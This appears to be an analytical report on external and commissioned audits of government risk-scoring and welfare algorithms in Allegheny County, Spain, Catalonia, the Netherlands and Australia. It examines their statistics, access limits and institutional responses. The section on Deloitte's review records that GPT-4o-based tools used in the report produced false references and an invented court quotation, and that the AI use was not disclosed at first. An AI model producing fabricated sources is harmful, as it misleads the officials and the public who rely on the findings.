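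The county said it added homelessness to the score in 2025 because of evidence that permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing "effectively eliminate" the risk of it. A person who would otherwise stay homeless therefore gains the most from a place in housing. The change moves the score from ranking people by how much harm they face towards ranking them by how much housing would help. The county does not credit the audit with the idea.

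The new homelessness model is not especially accurate either. Its AUC is 0.71, and in 2020 the developers abandoned a model of long-term homelessness with an AUC of 0.72. The two models predict different outcomes, but the county seems to have changed its view of what was worth predicting more than it improved its predictions. Its records still miss people who sleep out of sight of shelters and outreach workers. The developers had worried that a focus on homelessness would miss the people most likely to die, but the death rate among people scoring 8 to 10 was nearly the same under the new version (4.4%) as under the old (4.5%).

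### Women's share of the top scores

The update moves housing away from women, the group Eticas had asked the county to watch. Single people with a score of 10 and families with scores of 7 to 10 are the most likely to get a place. Allegheny County reports that women make up 23% of those single people under the new version, down from 30% under the old one, and head 71% of those families, down from 83%.

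The county says a score that includes homelessness will favour men because they are more likely to be homeless in the following year (38%, compared with 26% of women). It concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", but the effect on single women makes that hard to accept. About 600 places for single people came free in 2019, and if places followed the top scores, a fall of seven percentage points would mean roughly 40 fewer single women housed in a year.

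The difference in homelessness also seems too small to explain the whole result. In the data that Cheng and colleagues used, about 36% of single applicants after the launch were women. If the county's rates of 26% for women and 38% for men applied to single people, women would make up about 28% of those who became homeless again, which is more than 23%. The county's rates include families, so this is only a rough check.

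Since February 2023 the county has also used the Mental Health Allegheny Housing Assessment (MH-AHA) to help decide who gets a place in residential mental health programmes. It combines the AHA's two hospital models and leaves out jail and homelessness. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, women make up 46% of people who score 9 or 10 on the MH-AHA, but only 24% of people who score 10 on the AHA. The two figures may describe different groups of applicants, but they fit the suspicion that jail points lower women's rankings, and homelessness points now appear to do the same.

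None of this proves that the new score treats women unfairly. If men are more likely to stay homeless, a fair score could result in more of them getting housing. Comparing the false negative rates for men and women would help show whether the score is fair. Eticas made this comparison in 2020 and the county promised to keep doing so, but the county's report on the update gives only shares of the top scores.

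### Did the tool reduce racial disparities?

The 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues is the closest thing to an evaluation of the launch. They examined 6,542 assessments of single adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the launch. They counted people as served if a housing provider had enrolled them, even if they had not moved in. They also calculated the AHA score each earlier applicant would have had, so that they could compare decisions before and after staff could see the score.

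Staff followed the new tool. Before the launch, a person's AHA score had almost no relation to their chance of being served, once the researchers allowed for age, disability, chronic homelessness and other traits. After the launch, each additional point raised the odds of being served by about 35%.

On the old questionnaire, White applicants averaged 8.4 and Black applicants 7.5, on a scale of 1 to 16. Under the AHA, Black applicants averaged slightly higher than White applicants, 7.1 compared with 6.6 out of 10. Even so, the gap in services did not clearly close.

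| | White applicants served | Black applicants served | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 17.6% | 14.5% | 3.1 points |
| After the launch | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence of a smaller disparity, but their data cannot rule one out. The 95% interval for the change, calculated by the method used earlier for the audit's gaps, runs from a narrowing of about 3 points, which would have closed the gap, to a widening of about 5. Their regressions are similarly imprecise. For people scoring 9 or 10, the estimates lean towards a narrower gap, but this could be due to chance.

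The remaining disparity was concentrated among people who answered the alternative questions for applicants with limited records. After the launch, staff put these questions to 24.5% of White applicants and 11.8% of Black applicants. Of the people who answered them, 30.0% of the White applicants and 15.4% of the Black applicants were served. Among everyone else, about 21% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants were served.

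This difference does not show that the questions are biased. Only 399 people answered them, and White applicants were more often chronically homeless or disabled, traits that give applicants priority under the county's rules. When the researchers adjusted for such traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although it remained large.

The alternative questions deserve their own audit because Eticas did not test them. The county still estimates that it lacks enough data for a score in about 5% of cases, but staff used the questions for 18% of the single adults in this study. The 2025 update also made the two methods less alike. Homelessness now makes up half of the main score, but the county reports an AUC of only 0.55 for predicting it with the alternative questions. People with little data on record may therefore be competing for the same flat as others while being scored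 on something different.

The pandemic makes any comparison over this period uncertain. Pennsylvania's stay-at-home order came five months before the launch, and the county changed its housing programmes in response. The study also leaves out families, young people and anyone who was neither Black nor White, so it provides no further evidence on the audit's poor results for people of other races. It does not compare women with men or measure whether anyone was better off.

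The paper was also not the independent evaluation the county had promised. Its four researchers include Vaithianathan, Alexandra Chouldechova, who wrote the COMPAS study described earlier and had commented on the AHA's methodology, and a former intern in the county's human services department. They disclose these ties and say that the county could comment on the paper but could not block it. The conflict of interest is less worrying because their main result was unfavorable to the tool.

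### How the county cites the audit

In its 2026 FAQ, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that "Eticas found that AHA performed better than VI-SPDAT across all protected groups." The published audit contains no such comparison. Castillo and colleagues mention VI-SPDAT, the old questionnaire, only as an "existing actuarial tool" that the new model would replace, and give no results for it.

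The claim may be a misremembered version of the developers' own comparison of the two tools. But women and Black families lost places in the developers' simulation, so that comparison would not support the claim even if it were correctly attributed. The county adds that the 2025 version outperforms the questionnaire "for all races and across all outcomes". It does not mention women and men, and the FAQ has no figures for any group.

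Overall, the AHA does predict better than the questionnaire, though one of the county's comparisons exaggerates the lead. The FAQ gives the share of people with each event whom each tool placed in its "top 10%". For mental health stays the figures are 26% for the AHA and 6.9% for the questionnaire. Anyone can check the size of these top groups, because

share caught = size of the group × precision ÷ how common the event is

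The county's figures for the AHA imply a group of about 10%, as they should. Its questionnaire figures for mental health stays, emergency visits and jail bookings all imply a group of about 6%, if the events were as common as in the records Eticas used. The county seems to have compared old results for a smaller group with new results for a larger one. With groups of equal size, the AHA would catch about twice as many people as the questionnaire, instead of over three times as many.

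Elsewhere the county's wording is more careful, but it still claims more than the audit could show. In the methodology report, Allegheny County describes Eticas's review as finding few concerns about fairness and then calls this "an improvement in the racial equity of housing services". The audit finished before the launch, so it could not show an improvement in services. On its web page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services goes further and writes that the model "has been shown to improve equity" in the allocation of housing. Cheng and colleagues studied services after the launch and could not confirm that the model improved racial equity.

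The page also refers readers to the Eticas audit in its section on the fairness of the MH-AHA. The county began using that tool almost three years after the audit, for a different kind of housing, and it relies on two models that Eticas tested only as parts of a combined score. On that page, the county promises further "external audits" of both tools, but the only one it lists is from 2020.

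## What can auditors find out when the agency does not cooperate?

Allegheny County gave Eticas its records and answered its questions. When an agency refuses, auditors have to use public information or data they can collect themselves. The table shows what auditors can find out with different kinds of access.

| What the auditors have | What they can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
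| Public documents and interviews | What the tool is for, how staff use it, and problems people have had with it | Error rates, and how common those problems are |
| Test inputs and outputs | How the score changes when one answer changes | Whether the scores match what later happens to people |
| Case records with scores and outcomes | Error rates for each group, and how often staff overrule the score | Why the model makes its errors, and any need that the records miss |
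| The full model, code and training data | The causes of a score, and faults in the data or software | Whether the tool leaves anyone better off |

Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum describe several methods for outsiders in *Community-led AI Audits*. Auditors can open fake accounts with different traits ("sock puppets"), send a system many queries and save the answers, ask users to donate their data, or compare a tool's predictions with published outcomes. The first two suit websites, where anyone can open an account, but rarely government tools, because a fake case would mean a false police report or benefit claim. Outsiders who audit these tools therefore rely mostly on interviews and official statistics.

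### VioGén, the Spanish police score for partner violence

Spain's Interior Ministry has used VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the version used from 2019, a police officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. A second scale, added in 2019, estimates the risk of homicide.

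For *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas first tried to get the ministry's cooperation. It asked for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It then offered a free, confidential audit. Officials received the idea well but did not act on it, and they never gave Eticas the data it requested behind the tool. In 2021 Eticas began an adversarial audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence.

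The auditors interviewed 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021, surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two representatives of the foundation. They also used the Spanish judiciary's public records on 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. From these records they selected the 126 women who had previously gone to the police and were killed between 2009 and 2019 in regions that use VioGén.

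Over 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it straight after being attacked, and one had an anxiety attack while answering and went to hospital. About 35% never learned their risk level. One woman of migrant origin said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. In another city, officers took the complaint and VioGén scored her as high risk.

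The ministry's own data might never have revealed that case, because a woman the police turn away gets no score. But all the women came from one support network, so the percentages may not apply to other women, as Eticas acknowledges.

The statistical findings are much weaker. The judiciary's records show whether each woman had a protection order but not her VioGén score. Of the 126 women who had reported violence and were later killed, 71 (56%) had no protection order, and Eticas counted these 71 as VioGén's false negatives. But judges decide on protection orders, and they may refuse one to a woman with a high score or grant one to a woman with a low score. The 56% is therefore a serious finding about Spain's protection of women, but it does not measure VioGén's errors.

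Using only deaths creates another problem. Suppose 200 women are in mortal danger, and the police identify and protect 160 of them. If protection saves 120 of these women and the other 40 are killed, along with the 40 whom the police missed, then half of the 80 dead women had protection. An auditor who saw only the deaths would conclude that the police had missed half the women in danger, when they had missed a fifth. (These numbers are invented.)

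The audit claims that VioGén "systematically" gave lower scores to murdered women without children. Its evidence is that six of the 21 childless women (29%) had a protection order, compared with 48 of the 100 mothers. The gap is 19 percentage points, and its 95% interval, calculated as for the Allegheny audit, runs from 2 points in the other direction to 41 points. Eticas reports the gap as 44% because it divides it by the overall rate. The audit also compared five traits, which made it more likely to find a gap like this in one of them by chance.

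In the audit's tables, 44% of women with a child under 18 had an order, compared with 18 of the 32 women (56%) whose children were all adults. This also casts doubt on the idea that the authorities simply took more care of mothers, because women with young children should then have had the most protection. Eticas notes that none of the 13 indicators on the homicide scale concerns children. Most of the deaths happened before that scale existed, so they cannot be used to judge how well it works.

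Eticas also claims that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford, and that budget cuts therefore reduce women's chances of protection. The developers did consider police resources when they set the cutoffs between levels, but the audit has no budget data, and its own table is inconsistent with a fixed limit on high scores. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from about 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021, while the number of active cases also grew.

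Another finding is that about 73% of the women killed in the period had never reported their partner to the police. This is sound but is little evidence about the algorithm, because no police questionnaire can assess a woman who has not come forward. The remedy would have to be outside VioGén.

The audit makes a good case for giving independent researchers the ministry's data, but it does not show that the score is biased. Eticas says that an external audit can never be conclusive and should raise the right questions. The audit's findings on childless women would have been more useful if they had been presented as a question.

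In January 2025 the ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which dropped the "unappreciated" level that the audit had criticised. The Ana Bella Foundation says on Eticas's website that the audit contributed to the new version, but the ministry has not confirmed this. The ministry was also under pressure from a July 2024 *New York Times* investigation, which found that VioGén had rated a woman as low risk before her husband killed her (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*).

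### Two audits of RisCanvi

Catalonia runs its own prisons and has used a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners since 2009. RisCanvi has a 10-item screening version and a 43-item full version, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter the answers, and the software rates each risk as low, medium or high. A judge considering parole sees the result in a report on the prisoner.

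Two audits of RisCanvi came out in 2024, one with inside access and one without. For the first, the data company Dribia Data Research had case records from the justice department and could examine the software. The department has published the findings as *Informe Tiresias* (2024). The table gives the report's results for the full version of RisCanvi. It counts a prisoner as missed if the tool rated the risk low or medium and the event then happened.

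| Risk | AUC | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 12% | 51% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 21% | 44% |
| Breaking the terms of the sentence | 0.64 | 24% | 56% |
| Reoffending | 0.65 | 6% | 81% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 10% | 72% |

The screening version missed every prisoner who broke the terms of their sentence. Dribia Data Research explains that the cutoffs keep false positives low, which unavoidably leaves many false negatives. Most high-risk labels may still be wrong, because the events are rare. If 5% of prisoners reoffend violently, roughly the overall rate Dribia gives, only about 13% of those rated high risk for violent reoffending would do so. The incorrect rating could make it harder for the other 87% to get parole.

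Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but the screening version missed the risk of self-harm more often among women, foreigners and people under 30. A newer type of model, trained on the same risk factors, could identify 10 to 20 percentage points more of the prisoners who later had an incident, with no more false positives.

An outsider could hardly have discovered that the software had no documentation, or that only one consultant at an outside supplier could change it. Dribia Data Research recommended publishing the code and anonymised data, and producing a report on accuracy and bias at least every six months. It also advised replacing the model or, failing that, reviewing the cutoffs.

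Eticas did its audit without the department's data, in partnership with the organisation Irídia. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed public data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a web summary, RisCanvi is neither reliable nor fair, prisoners often do not know that it exists or how it has rated them, and many professionals who work with it don't fully understand it. The summary gives no error rates. (The three large percentages and scores at the top of the page come from a different Eticas study, about period-tracking apps.)

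The interviews add information that Dribia's figures cannot, because a prisoner who does not know about a rating cannot correct a wrong answer in it. Dribia's false negative rates also give some support to the claim that the tool is unreliable. There is less support for the claim that it is unfair, at least for the full version. Eticas says it found "arbitrary correlations" between risk factors, but correlations in one group of released prisoners cannot show whether the tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

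Eticas also says that RisCanvi does not meet the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and oversight. Those requirements did not apply in 2024 and still don't apply to most high-risk tools.

Both of Eticas's audits treat the tool as almost automatic because staff rarely change its result. Police kept VioGén's score in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study, and a Catalan justice official gave AlgorithmWatch the same figure for RisCanvi. High agreement could mean that staff defer to the software or that they find its ratings reasonable. Staff also enter the answers, so they can influence a rating before they see it. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need to know what staff would have decided without the score.

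The Catalan justice department did not reply to Desmarais before publication, but Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the University of Barcelona researcher who led RisCanvi's development, did. He said that the tool reduces errors and has changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas's data. RisCanvi began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016. Pueyo has an interest in defending his tool, but his objection is fair. It applies less to Dribia's data, which run to 2020.

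Neither audit appears to have led quickly to a new model. In *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, Singh (2025) still names RisCanvi as a notable example of a tool that relies on outdated training data. Carlos Castillo, who led the Allegheny housing audit, was Singh's supervisor.

### Invited and uninvited reviews of a child welfare score

In Spain, the auditors who had less access made the harsher claims. Reviews of another Allegheny County tool suggest that access only partly explains such differences. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years.

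Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of social welfare at the University of California, Berkeley. They considered consent, stigma, errors and racial disparities, and concluded that using the tool was ethically appropriate if the county followed their recommendations. They argued that failing to use the most accurate method available would also be an ethical problem. That argument depends on the tool being more accurate than staff working without it, which their analysis did not test.

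The county then commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, of Stanford University, to study the tool's effects. They had the county's records of calls and decisions from before and after the launch. They found that after the launch, the children whom staff chose to investigate were somewhat more likely to need further help, and the share of children investigated did not rise. The gap between Black and White children in how often the county opened a case narrowed, but decisions not to investigate became slightly less accurate.

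In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, from the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, published an analysis that the county had not commissioned. They too used county data, and they examined a later version of the tool. They argued that its designers had made policy decisions when they chose technical settings. For example, the tool scores a household by its highest-scoring child, which tends to raise the scores of large families. It also uses past contact with systems such as juvenile probation, which a family cannot erase. The researchers showed that such choices affect how many Black families get the highest-risk label.

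The reviewers reached different verdicts mainly because they compared the tool with different things. Dare and Gambrill, and later the Stanford team, compared it with how staff had made decisions before, while Gerchick and colleagues compared it with other ways the county could have built it. A tool can improve on past practice and still be worse for some families than an alternative design.

The two teams also viewed investigations differently. The Stanford team counted a decision to investigate as accurate if, for example, the county then opened a case, which assumes the county was right to open it. The ACLU's researchers treated an investigation as a burden on the family and were less willing to accept the county's past decisions as a measure of danger to the child. More data would not have settled this disagreement, although a measure of harm from outside the child welfare system might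 have narrowed it.

### The BOSCO ruling and access to source code

Auditors may be able to compel an unwilling agency to cooperate. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, requested information about BOSCO from the ministry responsible for energy. Electricity companies use this program to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on their bills. Spain's transparency council decided in February 2019 that Civio could have the technical specification and test results but not the source code.

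Two courts upheld the refusal, in 2021 and 2024, but Spain's supreme court overturned their rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025). According to that judgment, the lower courts held that the code was the state's intellectual property and that publishing it would be dangerous. A senior IT official had warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach databases on people's income, disabilities and experience of gender violence. The appeal court added that the program was only a tool, and that people could still challenge the decision it led to.

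The problem with that last argument is that an applicant who is refused may not suspect that the program has applied the law wrongly, and the program will repeat the mistake for everyone in the same position. The security argument is more serious, but it applies mainly to the parts of the code that handle users and databases. At the hearing in July 2025, Civio asked, as a fallback, for only the part that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the program followed the legal criteria.

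On September 11, 2025, Spain's Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio, holding that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies. The state had to give Civio the source code (Wisner Glusko, 2025, *El impacto del Caso Bosco*). Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* summarises the principle as a bar on using intellectual property rights to prevent public scrutiny.

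The ruling is most useful for programs like BOSCO, which apply fixed legal rules. Anyone who can read the code can compare it with the law without seeing applicants' files. The ruling would help less with VioGén or RisCanvi. An auditor could learn from their code how answers become a score, but would still need case records to find out how often the score is wrong, and those records contain legally protected personal data.

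## What happens when auditors are called in after harm is suspected?

An agency that has never invited auditors may hire some once people publicly accuse it of harm. By then its tool has been in use for years, so the auditors can study what happened to people, which Eticas could not do in Allegheny County before the launch. The agency also has more to lose, because it may have to repay money or admit that it broke the law. A government body paid for the investigation in all three cases below. One investigation led to a national apology, and another ended with a report that the auditors never handed over.

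### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. DUO, which pays the grants, used a risk score to decide whose living arrangements to check. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), a student got a higher score for being young, taking a vocational course or living close to the parental home. Staff then chose whom to investigate, and inspectors visited those students' addresses. Students who failed the check had to repay the extra money and could get a fine.

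In June 2023 the Dutch news outlets NOS op 3 and Investico reported that the checks seemed to target students from immigrant families. Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*, a summary of the case, records their claim that more than 95% of students appealing against a DUO decision had a migration background. That figure also depends on who lost money and who chose to appeal, so it does not measure how DUO selected students. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, later told the lower house of parliament that he had stopped the risk model immediately. DUO switched to checking a random sample.

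DUO had missed earlier warnings. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that by 2010 DUO knew its staff were mainly selecting vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits, yet it left the risk profile unchanged. In October 2021 it asked the central government's audit service to examine the checks, but only for privacy. DUO had also checked for direct discrimination by asking whether its processes used data on people's origin. This check could not reveal the problem because the risk profile used no such data.

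After the press reports, the minister hired PwC Netherlands, an accounting and consulting firm, to investigate the whole checking process. DUO hired the non-profit Algorithm Audit to analyse the risk profile and the steps that followed it. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* calls this second study independent external research, while the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024) calls it internal research that DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit. DUO also included the study in its own investigation, *Intern Onderzoek CUB* (2024).

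### Measuring bias without data on ethnic origin

DUO had no records of students' ethnic origin, so neither auditor could directly compare how often it checked each group. PwC instead looked at where students lived and found that DUO had more often checked students from neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background, according to a memo from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science.

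Comparing neighbourhoods tends to make a gap look smaller than it is, because most neighbourhoods are mixed. Suppose DUO checked 6% of students with a migration background and 2% of all others, wherever they lived. Where 60% of students have a migration background, it would check 4.4% of them all (0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 2%). Where only 10% do, it would check 2.4%. The first neighbourhood's rate is 1.8 times the second's, although students with a migration background are three times as likely to face a check. (These numbers are invented.)

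PwC found that staff carried out more checks in areas with relatively many immigrants (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The comparison can also mislead because some of those extra checks would have fallen on neighbours of Dutch descent. PwC's evidence was also incomplete, since DUO had written down little about its methods and had lost some of its old analyses when their retention period ended.

Algorithm Audit tried a method that needs no data on protected groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* explains how the software groups people with similar characteristics into clusters and looks for clusters with unusually high average risk scores. Experts then consider whether members of a protected group are likely to be concentrated in those clusters. The researchers applied the method to more than 250,000 students, and the clusters reflected known differences between students of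 Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background.

Such clusters are only a starting point. The researchers' simulations show that the software can report bias where there is none, for example when an analyst uses the same data to form the clusters and to compare them. DUO's risk score also came from just three characteristics, so clusters based on those characteristics would largely reproduce the scoring rules. Auditors could not use them to determine how many of the high-scoring students had a migration background.

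The national statistics office, CBS, holds data on where people and their parents were born. It gave Algorithm Audit the missing figures as totals for groups of students, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any individual student's origin. They found bias against students with a non-European migration background throughout the checking process. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) quotes Dijkgraaf's conclusion that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". This would be expected if the earlier estimates had relied on mixed neighbourhoods.

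### The Dutch apology and repayments

On March 1, 2024, Dijkgraaf sent both reports to parliament and apologised on behalf of the government. According to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, the investigations found no direct discrimination. But Dijkgraaf concluded from PwC's work that there had been indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without good reason.

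The lack of a good reason for treating students differently mattered as much as the gap itself. According to the ministry's memo, DUO had designed the checks without a scientific basis, and neither DUO nor the ministry had maintained them properly. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) examined each risk criterion individually. The government cited this report in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), where it accepted that type of education was not relevant enough to misuse of the grant to justify the difference in treatment.

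Dutch equal-treatment law covers ethnic origin but not type of education. A vocational student of Dutch descent could therefore face extra checks for the same bad reason and have no discrimination claim under that law. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) says that racialised students and vocational students were both more likely to be investigated, and calls for strict regulation of risk profiling.

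On November 11, 2024, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science told parliament that the government would reverse every financial measure DUO had taken on the basis of the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. The government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 current and former students. It reasoned that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully, so the decisions could not stand, whatever the student's background.

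This spared students from having to prove that DUO had discriminated against them personally, which few could have done. It also means that students who really were living with their parents get their money back. Students who went through a home visit and kept their grant had no payment to recover, although the visit may have been just as discriminatory.

On the same day, the Dutch privacy regulator published its own finding against DUO. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that the regulator found a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

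### Deloitte's review of Australia's jobseeker penalties

Since 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) has applied to people who must look for work or attend appointments to receive benefits. When its computer system records a missed requirement, it can automatically suspend the person's payment. Repeated failures can lead to a smaller payment or none.

The department that runs it, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, doubted its legality before hiring any auditors. From April 2022 the law gave officials discretion over certain cancellations, but the process kept cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion. The department stopped those cancellations in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later found that 964 people had lost payments this way. According to Austaxpolicy, the Ombudsman concluded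 that the cancellations were unlawful.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations ordered a review from Deloitte on December 23, 2024, under a contract worth A$440,000. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes the brief as an examination of the system against operational policy, business rules and IT. Deloitte's main task was to trace the rules in the software back to the policy and law meant to authorise them. If a rule has no such source, the system may be penalising people without legal authority, even when it works as its programmers intended.

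Deloitte produced a short statement of assurance in June 2025 and a long final report dated July 4, and the department published both in August. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system operated reliably or lawfully, according to ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a press release from Australia's main welfare advocacy body. ACOSS quotes Deloitte's finding that "penalties and payment suspensions are automatically applied without sufficient safeguards". *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, a repost of a press article, adds that Deloitte found software defects and poor links between the system's rules and the legislation.

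Failing to give assurance means that the evidence did not show the system to be lawful, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that it broke the law. The rules may have been wrong, or the records may have been too poor to tell. Either is a serious problem for someone whose payment the system has stopped.

### False references in the Deloitte report

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the final report cited publications that did not exist. *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*, a news digest, says he identified more than a dozen false references. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In August 2025, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about citations of court cases, according to emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*.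 The department had published the report without noticing these errors.

A corrected version followed, dated September 26 and published on October 3. It removed the false references and disclosed that the method had included tools built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The department licensed and hosted those tools. Deloitte later acknowledged that it had not at first told the department about using AI. On October 14, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department's secretary, Natalie James, and wrote that its staff had not followed the firm's review procedures. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

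Deloitte's corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. The firm was judging its own mistakes, but there are better reasons to accept the main finding. Whether a rule in the software matches the law depends on the software and the law, not on any academic article. The Ombudsman also reached a harsher conclusion about some of the cancellations in a separate investigation. Even Rudge was reluctant to dismiss the whole report, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

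The supporting arguments deserve less trust. Rudge noted that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggests that the original claim did not come from a particular source. The method also used GPT-4o. If the model helped match software to rules, it could have made mistakes there too, and correcting the bibliography would not reveal them. Anyone relying on a specific finding about the software should ask for the evidence behind it.

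The department says it has begun work on the urgent actions the review identified. On February 3, 2026, it replaced the report with a third edition containing further corrections. The government, not jobseekers, received the refund for Deloitte's errors. In response to the review, ACOSS called for an end to payment suspensions, which the department was still applying, and for the permanent abolition of the framework.

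### Robodebt and income averaging

The third case, Robodebt, began eight years earlier in another Australian department, the Department of Human Services. The scheme was meant to recover benefits that people had supposedly received by under-reporting their earnings. The department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the system divided the annual income equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

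Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. When the system uses that average, she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was on benefits. Averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

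The department could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand. It planned about 867,000 automated investigations over three years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. In the pilot, 60% of people did not respond, so the department calculated their debts from tax data. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income might not comply with social security law.

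By the end of 2016, the scheme faced public criticism that its debts were wrong and possibly unlawful. In January 2017, the department paused it to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. On January 31, the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, called a PwC partner about an outside review.

### What the department asked PwC to do

PwC's Australian firm agreed the brief with officials in less than two weeks. On February 8 it revised its proposal several times at the department's request and removed references to "debt". Shane West, a PwC partner, later said the review was not supposed to cover debt collection. The final proposal listed the legal basis of the department's rules among the things to consider. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the scope excluded what mattered most, the accuracy of debts based on averaged income.

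PwC's fee was A$853,859 before tax, with half due after it had mapped the existing process and half at the end. The order required a report and allowed about eight weeks for the work.

PwC's team worked in the department's offices, near the officials running the scheme. They mapped each step of the process, held workshops with staff and analysed data on past cases. They also helped to run the scheme they were reviewing. By late March they had developed new criteria for selecting people more likely to have debts, and had supplied a project manager to make short-term changes. If the past debts in their data included debts calculated by averaging income, the new criteria would also have tended to select people with irregular incomes, because averaging produces false debts for them.

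Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge, supervised the work closely. An official wrote in March that she was interested in "how we can increase revenue while minimising outlays in the next weeks". He added that the pressure came from the secretary and the minister. In April Golightly sent PwC detailed changes to its presentation. Late one evening she suggested adding that online processing was still the right approach, if PwC agreed, and a partner accepted the suggestion within 13 minutes. Later that month West asked a colleague how far PwC was presenting Golightly's message instead of its own analysis.

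### The report that PwC never delivered

PwC presented its results to the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, on May 22, 2017, and had a 106-page draft report eight days later. In the executive summary, PwC called the scheme's overall intent sound but said that the department's implementation needed a redesign and the expected savings needed revision. A government minister later told parliament that the draft showed an error rate of at least 27%, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*.

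PwC never delivered a final version. In early June an official asked the firm to send its second invoice, and the department paid it in full. The invoice listed an "implementation strategy" and an "implementation roadmap". One official had received a paper copy of an earlier draft but does not appear to have shared it with colleagues.

The public learned of the unfinished report through the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that the next government set up in 2022. The New Daily (2023) reported that at a hearing in February 2023, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said West's evidence suggested that the department had given PwC "a nod and a wink" to bury the report. Holmes's final report concluded that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver its report because the details would damage the department's reputation and Campbell's own.

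In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reached a different conclusion, finding that Golightly had more likely than not made the decision without Campbell's involvement. Golightly had managed the contract and had tried to influence the results, while Campbell denied under oath that she had any part in the decision. But neither PwC nor the department had a written record of the instruction, and Golightly had died before the Royal Commission, so she could not give her account.

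The two inquiries also disagree about what the department was hiding. The Royal Commission considered the draft report much more critical than the presentation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found the two equally damning in substance and concluded that the department wanted to keep the report from the public, not the minister. Officials could protect the presentation as a Cabinet document, but someone might leak a report or obtain it under freedom-of-information law.

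An official report of a 27% error rate would have helped people challenge their debts and made Robodebt much harder to defend. Publication might still not have ended the scheme, because the draft called for a redesign and PwC had not been asked to test income averaging.

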